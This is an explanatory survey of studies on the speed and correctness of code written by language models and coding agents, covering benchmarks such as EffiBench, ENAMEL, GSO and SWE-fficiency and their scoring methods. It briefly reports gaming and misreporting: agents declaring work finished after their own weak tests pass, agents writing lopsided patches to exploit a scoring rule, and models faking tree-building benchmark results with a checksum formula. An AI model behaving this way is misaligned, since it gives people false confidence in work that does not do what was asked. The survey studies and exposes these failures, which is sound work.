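# Slow and Incorrect Code from Language Models: Studies of Program Speed and Codebase Understanding

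## What slow and incorrect code means, and how it is measured

Large language models generate text, including program code, and by late 2026 they write a large share of all new software. Researchers who test this code keep finding two weaknesses. Programs that give the right answer often run slower than an expert's version would, and the models often change an existing project without accounting for how the rest of it works. Both weaknesses are easy to miss because a program can pass every test its graders run and still be slow, or be wrong in a part nobody tested.

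### From a prompt to a finished change

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, handles a prompt, such as a request for a function that removes duplicates from a list. Software converts the prompt into tokens, which are whole numbers that stand for words or pieces of words. The model generates new tokens one at a time, drawing each from a set of probabilities, and software converts them back into text. None of these steps involves running the program, and the same prompt can yield a different program the next time because the draws are random.

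A coding agent, which can run code, is a language model inside a loop. The software that runs the loop is called the harness, which Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* describes as the scaffold that manages context, tools and control flow. Instead of an answer, the model may output a command to search the project for a word, open a file, replace some lines or run the tests. The harness checks that the command is allowed, has the operating system carry it out, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. In an example from the UT Austin lecture *Coding agent fundamentals*, the command runs a project's tests, and the line "2 failed, 14 passed in 3.1s" becomes part of the model's next input. The loop ends when the model produces a message for the user and no further command.

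The prompt grows with every round, but each model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens for input and output together. Codex replaces the history with a shorter version when it gets too long. A large codebase (all the source code of one software project) will not fit in the window, so an agent works from the files it has opened and has little information about the others. The harness also affects the quality of the work. In an experiment by the company LangChain, cited in the UT Austin lecture, gpt-5.2-codex rose from 52.8 to 66.5 points on a test of terminal tasks after engineers changed only the harness. The largest single gain came from requiring the agent to run its checks, because it had previously stopped after re-reading its own code and finding no problems.

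Functional correctness, speed, and fit with an existing project are three separate properties of finished code. A program is functionally correct if it gives the right output for every valid input. Its speed is how long it takes to produce that output. Code added to an existing project must also fit, meaning that everything that depended on the old code still works.

### Right answer, 5 billion steps

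The obvious way for a program to remove duplicates from a list of customer numbers is to build a second list of the numbers kept so far. The program compares each new number with those in the second list and adds it if there is no match. If the original list has 100,000 numbers, all different, the first number requires no comparisons, the second requires one, the third two, and the last 99,999. For n distinct items the total is n(n − 1)/2, which here is about 5 billion.

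A faster version keeps the output list but searches a hash set instead. A hash set uses each item's value to compute where it belongs in memory, so a lookup can go straight there. On average, a lookup takes about as long in a set of a million items as in a set of ten. The whole job needs about 100,000 lookups.

| Distinct items | Comparisons when searching a list | Lookups in a hash set |
|---|---|---|
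| 10 | 45 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 4,999,950,000 | 100,000 |
| 200,000 | 19,999,900,000 | 200,000 |

Programmers write O(n²) for work that grows with the square of the input size and O(n) for work that grows in proportion to it. Doubling the list roughly quadruples the comparisons but only doubles the lookups. The notation leaves out how long each step takes. A lookup takes longer than a comparison, so the O(n²) version may be faster for very short lists. At 100,000 items, it takes 50 seconds on a computer that makes 100 million comparisons a second, while the hash set takes a hundredth of a second at 10 million lookups a second.

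Both versions pass a test with ten items, and both finish too quickly for anyone to notice a difference. Published benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) have had this flaw. *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs* (Le, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the task of checking whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The ordinary solution is O(n³) and the supposedly fast reference solution is O(n²), but the longest list in the benchmark's tests has six numbers.

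Speedup is the running time before a change divided by the running time after it, so 2× means half the time. Suppose a larger program takes 55 seconds, 50 of them in the search for duplicates. With a hash set, the program takes about 5 seconds, a speedup of 11×. If the programmer had instead eliminated all the other work and left the search alone, the speedup would have been 1.1×. The search is the program's bottleneck, the part that takes most of its running time. Programmers find bottlenecks with a profiler, a tool that records how much time or memory each part of a program uses.

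Code speed has no natural passing threshold, so benchmark builders usually base one on human work. Some benchmarks test short programs, and others test whole projects. For whole projects, the standard is an expert patch, the change that a human developer made to speed up the same code. Many of these patches come from pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers merge or reject. *PerfAgent* (2026) points out that matching an expert patch is a stricter requirement than that of bug-fixing tests, where a patch only has to be correct.

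Epoch AI's *GSO* describes one such benchmark. The agent receives the project as it stood before the expert's change, a script that uses it, and a request to make the script run faster while keeping the project "functionally equivalent to the original". If the expert cut the running time from 10 seconds to 2 and the agent cuts it to 4, their speedups are 5× and 2.5×, and the speedup ratio (the agent's divided by the expert's) is 0.5. GSO's main score, Opt@1, is the share of tasks on which a single attempt is correct and reaches at least 95% of the expert's speedup. In this example, the agent would have to finish in about 2.1 seconds or less. The prompt also forbids tuning the code to the script's particular inputs. Code that just stored the answers to those inputs would earn a high score but be no faster on other inputs, which is a form of benchmark gaming.

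### Right function, broken caller

The fast version can be shortened to one line of Python that puts all the customer numbers into a hash set and turns the set back into a list. But Python's sets do not preserve order, so the new function returns the numbers in an arbitrary order instead of the order in which customers signed up, as the old one did. The function's own tests still pass because they only count the results and check that none is missing. Code in another file calls the function, takes the first number on the list as the shop's longest-standing customer, and sends that person an anniversary discount. That code now sends the discount to the wrong customer without any error message.

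*Who Broke Me?* (Chen, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case of the same kind, caused by an upgrade rather than an AI. A chat plugin that runs polls about coffee shops used lodash, a library of JavaScript functions. In an old version, calling sample() with a count of 3 returned an array of three random items, but a newer version ignores the count and returns one item. The plugin's call still ran, but the plugin ended up with an empty list of venues and failed six tests, whose error traces named only the test file. Changes like this account for 162 of the 296 cases in *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (2026), a literature review, where a library's behaviour changed but its interface did not.

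Models cause the same damage when they edit one file at a time. In *When LLM-Generated Refactorings Ripple*, Waseem, Ahmad and Abrahamsson (2026) had five model configurations restructure Java files in ways that should have left behaviour unchanged. Of 1,455 complete results, 106 (7.3%) broke at least one caller that the researchers' tools could detect. The researchers had picked files that other code relies on, so the rate for an average file is probably lower, though their tools may have missed some breaks. *SWE-Hub* (2026) uses the term "ripple regressions" for failures that appear far from the edit that caused them, in code that used to work.

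Regressions also build up over time. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten current agents sequences of 20 requests, each building on the code left by the previous one. Depending on the model, a later request broke a previously passing test in 23% to 43% of attempts.

### Why passing tests does not prove correctness

Code is functionally correct only if it works for every valid input, but a test suite tries only a sample of inputs, chosen by whoever writes the tests. A function that takes two 32-bit whole numbers has about 18 quintillion possible pairs of inputs. Testing them all at a billion per second would take more than 580 years.

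An agent that writes its own tests can make the same mistake in the test as in the code. Cuadron and Gupta found that agents declare a request finished once their own tests pass, and that these tests barely lower the chance of an error. Benchmarks therefore grade with hidden tests, which the model does not see while it works. In SWE-bench, a widely used set of real bug reports from open-source projects, the hidden tests come from the developers who fixed the bug. Grading runs only the test files that those developers changed with the fix, and *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) notes that these files may not cover everything a different patch might affect. *SWE-ABS* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of gap: tests that never run the changed code, and tests that run it but check so little that a superficial fix passes.

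Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Proof*, measured how many incorrect patches pass a benchmark's hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from Anthropic, passed the hidden tests on 85.0% of 500 SWE-bench tasks. The researchers then had other AI agents write new tests to try to break each passing patch, and counted a new test only if the expert patch passed it and the model's patch failed. After this audit, 58.2% of the tasks still counted as solved, a drop of 26.8 points, or nearly a third of the patches that had passed. The audit may be somewhat harsh, since it takes the expert patch as the standard even for inputs not discussed in the bug report, but differences of taste probably don't explain a gap that large.

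Tests also reject correct solutions, for instance when they require a detail that the task description never mentioned. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI gave this as one reason to stop using SWE-bench Verified, a hand-checked part of SWE-bench, and recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI later estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro were broken too.

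Its other reason was contamination, the presence of test tasks or their solutions in a model's training data. Models learn from public code, and most benchmarks consist of it, so a high score may partly reflect memory, though how much is hard to say. Cuadron and Gupta found that three Claude models could reproduce 14% to 19% of sampled code changes from their benchmark's projects almost word for word, but did not do measurably better on the projects they had memorised. The margins of error were 12 to 18 points, which is wide enough to hide a real advantage.

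### Why speed is harder to grade

A program's running time varies from run to run, even though a correctness test on the same program normally gives the same verdict each time. The operating system interrupts a program to let others run, the processor's cache (a small, fast memory) may or may not already hold the data, and background processes compete for the processor and cache. Le and colleagues point to a benchmark task whose "faster" solution only puts the same conditions in a different order. The benchmark had timed each program once. When the researchers ran both versions 30 times, a common minimum in performance research, they found no statistically significant difference. Across 1,538 tasks from four benchmarks of short programs, only 6.11% of the reference solutions that were supposed to be faster were measurably faster. Noise explains part of this, and undersized inputs explain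 much of the rest. In a sample of 308 of the failed comparisons, 209 solutions contained a plausible improvement that the tests were too small to reveal.

Repeating a measurement averages out random noise but does not remove a bias that affects every run alike. In *Producing Wrong Data Without Doing Anything Obviously Wrong!* (2009), Mytkowicz, Diwan and colleagues changed the size of an environment variable, a setting stored in memory that their small test program never used. The program's running time often changed by about 33%, and once by almost 300%, because changing the variable's size moved the program's data to different memory addresses, some of which suited the hardware better. In another test, an optimisation appeared to give an 8% gain or a 7% loss depending on the order in which the compiler's output files were joined. Each result held up over repeated runs, so a careful researcher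 with a single setup could have reported either. They proposed varying the setup at random and comparing the whole spread of results.

Hardware also affects measured speed. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, re-ran 740 expert patches three times on each of four types of cloud machine. In all three benchmarks they checked, some expert patches were slower than the original code in at least one run.

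Tests of agents need to repeat the attempt as well as the timing, because a second attempt at the same task can produce a different patch. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks for *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* to measure the effect. A score from one attempt per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which attempt they counted. A new model or harness that beats an old one by two or three points on a single run may therefore not be better.

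## Tests of short programs for speed

Most measurements of the speed of model-written code come from short programs. The model receives a small, self-contained problem, such as merging two sorted lists, and normally writes a program in one attempt, without running or timing it. Researchers run the program on a set of tests and discard it if any answer is wrong. They time the rest, usually against a human solution to the same problem, and average the results over a hundred problems or more.

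Many of the benchmark problems come from LeetCode, a website where programmers practise for job interviews and which automatically checks and times each submission. Others come from HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems from 2021. Much of the disagreement between the benchmarks' results comes from differences in the human solution they use for comparison, the size of their inputs and how they count wrong answers.

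### The first benchmarks

In *EffiBench*, Huang, Qing and colleagues (2024) chose 1,000 LeetCode problems that call for a standard technique such as sorting or binary search. As the human reference for each problem, they used the top-starred solution in the site's discussion forum. They tested 42 models. GPT-4's correct programs took 3.12 times as long to run as the reference on average and 13.89 times as long in the worst case. In one example, the task was to merge two sorted lists. GitHub's Copilot joined the lists and sorted the result with bubble sort, an O(n²) method, while GPT-4 went through the two lists once, always taking the smaller of the next two items. Huang and colleagues suspect that models write slow code because most solutions in their training data are not optimal.

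The 42 models wrote programs of very similar speed. Their average run times were between 2.59 and 3.44 times the reference, while the share of problems they solved ranged from 0.4% to 65.4%. StarCoder2-15B had the best average, 2.59, but it solved only 0.7% of the problems, so that average is based on about seven programs. On 210 problems that all seven commercial models solved, their averages ranged only from 3.05 to 3.27. The programs ran for roughly 0.4 seconds on average, so the similar ratios may partly reflect a fixed overhead such as start-up time.

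*Mercury* (2024) has 256 LeetCode tasks and scores a program by the percentage of collected past solutions to the same task that ran slower. For example, a program that finished in 521 milliseconds scored 86.18%. The literature review *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports that models' scores on this measure were clearly lower than their pass rates.

EvalPerf, the benchmark in *Evaluating Language Models for Efficient Code Generation* (2024), has 121 tasks with inputs that need a lot of computation. It compares the speed of each new program with that of reference solutions. *SelfCodeAlign* (2024), which used the benchmark, explains a score of 79.9% as matching the efficiency of 79.9% of programs written by language models, so the score does not directly compare models with human programmers. *Beyond Passing Tests* cites a finding from EvalPerf that larger models did not reliably write faster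 code.

### eff@k, a score for programs that run out of time

A program stopped at a ten-second limit might have needed eleven seconds or might never have finished, so a benchmark that records its time as ten seconds makes it look faster than it is. *How Efficient is LLM-Generated Code?* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) introduces ENAMEL, a benchmark designed to deal with this problem. It keeps 142 HumanEval problems and leaves out those too trivial to time. For each problem it keeps, a human expert wrote the fastest solution they could find.

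Every ENAMEL problem has several levels with larger and larger inputs, and one time limit T for all of them. Wrong programs score zero. At each level, a correct program scores

f = max(0, T − t) / (T − t\*)

where t is its slowest time at that level and t\* is the slowest time of the expert's solution. A program as fast as the expert's scores 1, and one that reaches the limit scores 0. The program's overall score, e, is a weighted average over the levels.

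Suppose the limit is 10 seconds and the expert's solution takes 1, 2 and 5 seconds at three levels. A model's program takes 1 second at the first level and 6 at the second, and runs out of time at the third. Its level scores are (10 − 1)/(10 − 1) = 1, (10 − 6)/(10 − 2) = 0.5 and 0. With equal weights, their average e is 0.5.

The measure eff@k is the expected score of the best of k attempts. Qiu and colleagues estimate it from n attempts, with their scores in order from the lowest, e(1), to the highest, e(n):

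eff@k = Σ [C(r − 1, k − 1) / C(n, k)] × e(r), for r from k to n

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k attempts out of n, and C(r − 1, k − 1) is the number of those picks in which e(r) is the best score. If three attempts score 0, 0.5 and 0.8, eff@1 is their average, 0.43. For eff@2, the three possible pairs have best scores of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.8, which average 0.7.

GPT-4 solved 83.1% of the problems on the first attempt but had an eff@1 of only 0.454. The score includes zeros for wrong answers and for levels where a program ran out of time, so it does not mean that GPT-4's programs took about twice as long as the expert's. Models did worst on 20 problems that reward a cleverer algorithm. Even the best of 100 attempts by ChatGPT averaged 0.483 on those problems.

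Qiu and colleagues also scored the human-written solutions that come with HumanEval. These scored 0.455, almost the same as GPT-4. On the larger inputs, 34 of them exceeded the time limit and 11 turned out to be wrong. GPT-4 thus scored about the same as programmers who had only needed a correct answer, and far below an expert who had set out to write the fastest possible code.

### EffiBench-X and the 62% figure

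In *EffiBench-X*, Qing, Zhu and colleagues (2025) extended the method to C++, Java, JavaScript, Python, Ruby and Go. They collected 623 problems from five programming-contest sites, favouring those published after October 2023 to reduce the chance that models had seen them in training. Their baseline was the fastest accepted human solution they could find. If a problem had no human solution in a language, they had OpenAI's o3-mini translate one from another language and told it to keep the algorithm unchanged.

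A correct program's score is the human time divided by the model's time, with a maximum of 1, and a wrong program scores 0. Of 26 models, Qwen3-32B from the Chinese company Alibaba had the highest average score, 62.21%. This average combines speed and correctness, though Qing and colleagues describe it as about 62% of human efficiency. Qwen3-32B solved only 70.41% of the problems, so wrong answers account for nearly 30 of the 38 points it lost. Its correct programs averaged about 88%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the most problems, 79.43%, but its correct programs averaged only about 60%.

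The cap at 1 also lowers scores. A program that beats the baseline on one problem cannot make up for a slow program on another, and even a model whose code was exactly as fast as the baseline would average slightly under 100% because of timing noise.

The same division separates speed from correctness in the results by language.

| Language | DeepSeek-R1, all programs | DeepSeek-R1, correct programs only | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all programs | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, correct programs only |
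|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 67% | 90% | 52% | 90% |
| Ruby | 64% | 93% | 49% | 92% |
| JavaScript | 63% | 89% | 50% | 86% |
| C++ | 61% | 81% | 45% | 80% |
| Go | 60% | 82% | 43% | 81% |
| Java | 52% | 71% | 46% | 82% |

Both models came closer to the human baseline in Python, Ruby and JavaScript than in C++, Go and Java. The gap was especially large for GPT-4o, whose correct programs averaged 78% in Python and 33% in C++. Qing and colleagues suggest that models have learned more efficient coding patterns for widely used scripting languages. The baseline may also contribute, because the best recorded human solutions vary in quality between languages and some were translations.

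### Faster than most people, slower than the best

Coignion, Quinton and Rouvoy (2024) appeared to find the opposite in *A Performance Study of LLM-Generated Code on Leetcode*. They submitted model-written programs to LeetCode, which reports the percentage of earlier accepted submissions that a new one is faster than. Correct programs from CodeGen-6B, a small model even at the time, were faster than 73% of earlier accepted submissions on average.

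The two findings are compatible because they compare models' programs with different human solutions. If the fastest human solution to a problem takes 50 milliseconds, the typical one takes 150, and a model's program takes 100, the program is faster than most human solutions but takes twice as long as the best one. LeetCode's ranking would show the first result, and EffiBench and EffiBench-X would show the second. Most people on LeetCode stop when the judge accepts their program, so the ranking is a fair comparison with ordinary work but not with expert work.

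The 73% figure has other weaknesses. CodeGen-6B solved only 4.5% of the problems on a first attempt, and these were probably the easier ones. Across all 18 models in the study, 7,481 of 210,120 programs passed the checks. The last check removed 4,863 programs that ran for more than ten seconds, so the study's timing comparisons left out much of the slowest code.

LeetCode's ranking also changes as people submit more solutions. Copilot's programs ranked at 77% when Coignion and colleagues submitted them first, and at 54% once the other models' solutions were in the pool. The site's timings are noisy too. In *PerfArena*, Rua, Mersha and colleagues (2026) submitted each of their programs to the judge five times. The slowest reading was typically 1.26 times the fastest, and in one case 8.5 times.

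### What makes the programs slow

*Performance analysis of AI-generated code* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examined Python and Java programs from Copilot, Copilot Chat, CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder, which all predate 2025. The researchers used profilers and programs that scan source code for known problems, and compared the results with the human solutions supplied with each benchmark. They sorted the causes of slowness into inefficient algorithms, inefficient loops, inefficient function calls and poor use of language features.

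One of their examples is a function that finds the prime factors of a number. DeepSeek-Coder's version tries possible divisors all the way up to the number itself. The human version stops at about the square root, because anything left over at that point must be prime. In shortened form:

```python
# Slow: tries divisors up to n
d = 2
while d <= n:
    if n % d == 0:
        result.append(d)
        n = n // d
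    else:
        d = d + 1

# Fast: same loop body, but stops near the square root
while d * d <= n:
    ...
if n > 1:
    result.append(n)
```

For the prime number 1,000,003, the slow version does about a million divisions and the fast one about a thousand. For 1,048,576, which is 2 to the 20th power, both need about 20. A test that happens to use numbers like 1,048,576 would show no difference in speed.

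The next example shows an inefficient function call. The task is to count how often each item occurs in a list:

```python
# Slow: count() rescans the whole list for every item
totals = {x: items.count(x) for x in items}

# Fast: one pass through the list
totals = Counter(items)
```

The slow version is O(n²) and the fast one is O(n). Le and colleagues found the same mistake in a human-written reference solution in EvalPerf, so it is not unique to models.

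Qing and colleagues classified cases from three newer models in a similar way. A poor choice of algorithm accounted for 28% to 37% of the cases, depending on the model, and a poor choice of data structure for only 6% to 8%. The rest were mostly repeated computation, clumsy implementation and slow reading or writing of data.

### Can the tests detect a faster program?

Le and colleagues (July 2026; see the previous section) re-measured EffiBench, ENAMEL, EvalPerf and Mercury. Overall, only 6.11% of the supposedly fast solutions were significantly faster than the ordinary ones. The share was 13.56% for EvalPerf, which has deliberately heavy inputs, and between 4% and 7% for the other three.

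The experiment compared two supplied solutions to check whether the tests could detect a difference in speed, so it is not evidence that model-written code is about as fast as human code. If a test cannot distinguish an O(n²) solution from an O(n³) one, a tie between a model and a human on that test is uninformative. The statistical test was also one-sided and could detect only improvements. The 93.89% that failed it therefore include solutions that were slower, gave wrong answers or ran out of time, as well as those that were equally fast.

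GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the "fast" solutions for all 1,000 EffiBench tasks, and Huang and colleagues had already found that model's code to be more than three times slower than the human reference. This weakens the headline number, since few of those solutions could be expected to come out ahead. Without EffiBench, however, the share that came out ahead is still only 38 of 538, or 7.1%.

The other problem is that Le and colleagues may have used HumanEval's original tests instead of ENAMEL's, in which case their conclusion would not apply to ENAMEL as designed. They tested 164 tasks under the name ENAMEL, and the longest input they found for the three-numbers problem had six items. Qiu and colleagues, who built ENAMEL, describe 142 tasks with large, expert-designed inputs.

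Two of the researchers read the code for the sample of 308 failed comparisons. In 209 of them, the fast solution had a plausible improvement, which was a different algorithm in 183 cases and a different data structure in 26. In another 84, the fast solution differed only in ways that should not affect speed, such as new variable names or a built-in function in place of a hand-written loop. In the remaining 15, the two solutions were identical.

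Le and colleagues then had language models write harder tests for 1,345 of the failed comparisons, leaving out the 99 from the sample where no gain was plausible. In each of two runs, one with DeepSeek-V3.1 and one with GPT-4o, a single model wrote the tests, diagnosed those that failed and repaired them. In one EffiBench task, programs must find the longest stretch of a text without a repeated character. The original tests for it used texts of at most ten characters, while the new ones used up to a million. With the harder tests, about a quarter of the 1,345 fast solutions proved significantly faster. The share was 45% to 49% among the 209 where the human readers had expected a gain. The rest of the 209 may be no faster, or the new tests may still be too weak to show a gain.

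The harder tests also changed the results for programs that models wrote. The table gives the number of tasks, out of 1,538, on which a model's program was significantly faster than the ordinary solution.

| Model | Original tests | Tests written by DeepSeek-V3.1 | Tests written by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | 680 | 698 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 96 | 396 | 402 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80 | 274 | 262 |

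The original tests hid most of the models' successes and most of the difference between the models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, beat the ordinary solution on about 45% of tasks. The table counts only wins, so it does not show how often or by how much the models lost. Because the models were compared with ordinary solutions, the results are compatible with Qiu and colleagues' finding that experts can do much better.

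### Results for newer models

By 2025, some models already wrote programs nearly as fast as ordinary human solutions. Le and colleagues cite a study by Islam and colleagues of 298 LeetCode tasks that all 20 tested models had solved. The human reference solutions took 74.16 milliseconds on average, compared with 75.64 for DeepSeek-V3's programs and 147.95 for GPT-4 Turbo's. These times are so short that start-up time may again partly explain why the human and DeepSeek-V3 averages are so close.

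In August 2026, models' code for data analysis was still clearly less efficient than human code. *DSEffi-Bench* (2026) tested 16 models on tasks that use Python's data-science libraries. GPT-5.4 solved the most tasks, 66.9%. Its correct programs scored 71.7% on efficiency, compared with 86.6% for the human reference. GPT-5.4-mini solved 47 fewer tasks but scored almost the same on efficiency, 71.6%. The leading model also varied by library, which suggests that a model may use the fast way to do something in one library but miss it in another.

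Rua and colleagues published the most recent comparison in November 2026, with 13 models and seven languages. They avoided many of the earlier difficulties with small inputs by keeping only the 99 of 1,973 LeetCode problems on which fast and slow submissions differ widely. They added ten heavier programs from the Computer Language Benchmarks Game, a long-running comparison of programming languages. Each model had one attempt at each problem in each language, and the researchers timed every correct program seven times on the same machine.

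OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best overall, solving 99.7% of the LeetCode tasks and all of the heavier ones. No other model significantly beat it on running time, memory or energy. The other models' programs took 1.14 to 1.61 times as long on LeetCode and 1.2 to 3.61 times as long on the heavier tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led on LeetCode in Python and PHP. Claude Fable 5.1 cost 2.6 times as much as GPT-6 Astra for each correct LeetCode program, but its programs were slower on average.

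Rua and colleagues did not include a human baseline because they could not find a suitable set of human solutions in all seven languages. Their results can therefore be used to rank the models, but not to tell whether any of them matches an expert. Current models can evidently produce much faster programs than the best of them, GPT-6 Astra, tends to write on a single attempt. On LeetCode, its programs took on average 1.73 times as long as the fastest correct program that any of the 13 models had written for the same task and language. On the heavier programs, they took 1.52 times as long.

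Rua and colleagues threw out some of the fastest programs. One Python solution by Claude Opus 5.5 to a planetary-motion problem compiled and called code in C, a much faster language, and ran 64 times faster than the next best. Four programs by other models were supposed to build and check large tree structures, but they calculated the final checksums with a formula and never built a tree. All five gave the right output, so an ordinary correctness test would have accepted them. The researchers caught them by reviewing any program that ran at least twice as fast as the typical one for its task.

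### Energy use

A slow program usually uses more electricity, and several studies have measured energy use directly. *Green Code or Costly Code?* (2026) summarises two of them. Tuttle and colleagues found that models beat the human solution in only 5.7% of 192 responses to LeetCode problems, and Apsan and colleagues found that human code kept its advantage on a server, a PC and a Raspberry Pi, a very small computer. *Green Code or Costly Code?* calls the lower efficiency of model-written code an empirical consensus, based partly on the EffiBench result for StarCoder2-15B, which rests on about seven programs. Rua and colleagues point out that earlier energy studies used different tasks, machines and procedures, so their results are hard to reproduce or compare.

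In their own measurements, models ranked nearly the same by energy as by running time, with a correlation of 0.91 on LeetCode and 0.97 on the heavier programs. Some of that agreement follows from the method, since they calculated the energy of a LeetCode solution as its running time multiplied by an average power that varied little. The match was looser on individual tasks, where the fastest program also used the least energy in 64% of the LeetCode comparisons and 80% of the others. One reason for the mismatches is that a program can finish sooner by using both of the machine's processor cores, which draws more power.

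## Benchmarks that ask agents to speed up real projects

Slow code is harder to fix in a large project than in a short program because a programmer has to find the bottleneck among thousands of functions and then change it without breaking the code that depends on it. Since May 2025, several groups have built benchmarks that test coding agents on this kind of work by comparing their patches with ones experts wrote.

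The main benchmarks are GSO, by Shetty, Jain and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Berkeley; SWE-Perf, by He, Liu and colleagues (2025), published two months later; and SWE-FFICIENCY, by Ma, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), which is the largest. Two of them use unit tests, short tests that developers write to check one part of a program.

| | GSO | SWE-Perf | SWE-fficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
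| Tasks | 102 | 140 | 498 |
| Codebases | 10, in several languages | 9, in Python | 9, mainly in Python |
| What the agent gets besides the code | A script to speed up | Names of target functions | A script to speed up |
| Test of speed | Several scripts by a language model | The project's unit tests | One script by a person |
| Test of correctness | Same output as before | The same unit tests | The project's unit tests |
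| Main score | Share of tasks with at least 95% of the expert's speed | Average running time saved | Average speedup ratio |

### From expert patches to tasks

Shetty and colleagues had a language model search the change histories of popular projects for changes that seemed to improve performance. For each one, they collected the edited files, the developer's message and any linked discussion. A model then used this material to write scripts that call the affected code as a real user might. One script answers a set of chat prompts with llama.cpp, a program for running language models. The researchers ran every script before and after the developer's change and kept the changes that clearly sped up several scripts. Finally, they reviewed the candidates by hand and removed those with weak tests or results they could not reproduce.

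The expert patches in GSO average 108 lines. About 60% of the tasks require edits in a language other than Python, because libraries such as NumPy have a Python interface but run their most demanding computations in compiled code.

He and colleagues found their tasks by measuring how long tests took to run. They collected 102,241 pull requests from the 12 projects behind SWE-bench and kept the 19,797 that passed their first filters, which mainly required that the change resolve a reported issue. They then ran the projects' unit tests on the code before and after each change. This took a lot of computing, since one of the projects, xarray, has more than 220,000 tests on average and a full run can take over an hour. In 1,696 cases, a test that used the changed code seemed to run faster afterward. After 20 repeat runs, only 140 cases showed a reliable gain of more than 5%.

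Unit tests are a poor measure of speed because developers keep them short; those in SWE-Perf take 0.28 seconds on average. Ma and colleagues therefore used unit tests only to check correctness. They searched pull requests for words such as "speedup", dropped any that edited the tests (a sign that the program's behaviour may have changed), and required at least one existing test to run the changed code. For each remaining pull request, they wrote a workload by hand, based on the developers' discussion. They kept a task if the expert's gain was more than twice the standard deviation of the timings. The workloads take about 4.5 seconds on average, and the expert patches speed them up by an average of 2.64×.

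### What the agent knows at the start

Agents in GSO and SWE-fficiency get the project, the script and the commands for rebuilding the code. They have three hours per task and work in OpenHands, an open-source harness with a file editor and a terminal. GSO's prompt, which Epoch AI reprints, suggests that the agent first explore the project and time the example, then edit the source, rebuild and time the example again. SWE-fficiency allows 100 actions, and the agent has to work out which of the project's tests cover the code it is changing.

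Shetty and colleagues give an example from Pillow, an image library. The script gets the number of frames in a TIFF file, which can hold several pictures. Pillow's old code loaded the frames one by one, and the work grew with the square of their number. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote code that follows the pointers from each frame to the next and counts the frames without decoding any picture. This made the work proportional to the number of frames, for a speedup of about 4.2×, and the patch passed.

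SWE-Perf (He et al.) gives models function names instead of a script. It withholds the tests because an agent that saw them could strip a function down to the parts the tests use. In the easier version, a model gets the files that the expert changed and the names of the functions to improve, and writes a patch in one attempt. In the harder version, an agent gets the whole project and the names of the functions that the tests call directly, an average of 30 per task. The slow code may be in another function that these call.

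In all of these benchmarks, the agent starts from a problem that a developer had already found and solved. The developer had to notice that something was slow, decide that it mattered to users, and judge that a faster version was possible, whereas the agent learns all of this from the task. A good score therefore means that the agent can match one human solution on a known workload. It doesn't show whether the agent could choose the right thing to optimise in a project where nobody had complained, or recognise code that isn't worth optimising.

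Ma and colleagues have a little evidence on this earlier step. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the expert patches and asked it to write workloads that the patches would speed up. Even with this help, 47% of its workloads showed no significant speedup. Gemini 2.5 Flash is a light model from 2025, so current models may well do better.

### How the benchmarks score a patch

GSO has several scripts per task, and a patch can speed up one while slowing down another. Suppose the speedups on two scripts are 0.1 and 1000, so that one script takes ten times as long as before and the other a thousandth of the time. Their geometric mean is √(0.1 × 1000) = 10, which looks like a large improvement. Their harmonic mean is

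2 / (1/0.1 + 1/1000) = 2 / 10.001 ≈ 0.2

The harmonic mean corresponds to total running time. If each script took one second before the patch, the two together now take 10.001 seconds instead of 2, so the user waits five times as long. Shetty and colleagues chose the harmonic mean because they had seen agents write lopsided patches that would have scored well under a geometric mean.

For Opt@1, GSO compares the agent's version directly with the expert's:

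S = n / Σ (agent's time on script i / expert's time on script i)

where n is the number of scripts and S has to be at least 0.95. For example, if the expert's version runs two scripts in 2 and 4 seconds and the agent's runs them in 1 and 8, S is 2 / (0.5 + 2) = 0.8. The agent fails, although it was twice as fast as the expert on one script. Researchers can also lower the threshold. At zero, every correct patch counts, however slow.

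SWE-Perf scores a patch by the percentage of running time it saves, with an allowance for noise. The researchers run each test 20 times on the old code and 20 times on the new, discard outliers, and take the largest saving that the timings support statistically. If a test's running time falls from about 10 seconds to about 8, the measured saving is 20%, but with noisy timings the score might be only 17%. A patch that breaks a test gets no credit for saving time. This measure compresses large gains, since a 2× speedup saves 50% of the time and a 100× speedup saves 99%.

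SWE-fficiency divides the agent's speedup by the expert's and sets no upper limit, so a patch can score above 1. If the expert's speedup is 5× and the agent's correct patch achieves 1.2×, the score is 1.2 / 5 = 0.24. A patch that fails the tests gets the same score as unchanged code, which here is 1 / 5 = 0.2, only 0.04 less than the correct patch.

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the ratios of the agent's speedup to the expert's, so it depends mostly on the worst tasks. Two of Ma and colleagues' examples, both from the data library pandas, illustrate this. On one task, the expert achieved a 20.5× speedup and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 2.3×, a ratio of 0.11. On another, the expert achieved 1.38× and GPT-5 Mini 1.98×, a ratio of 1.43. An agent with both results would have an ordinary average of 0.77 but a harmonic mean of 0.21.

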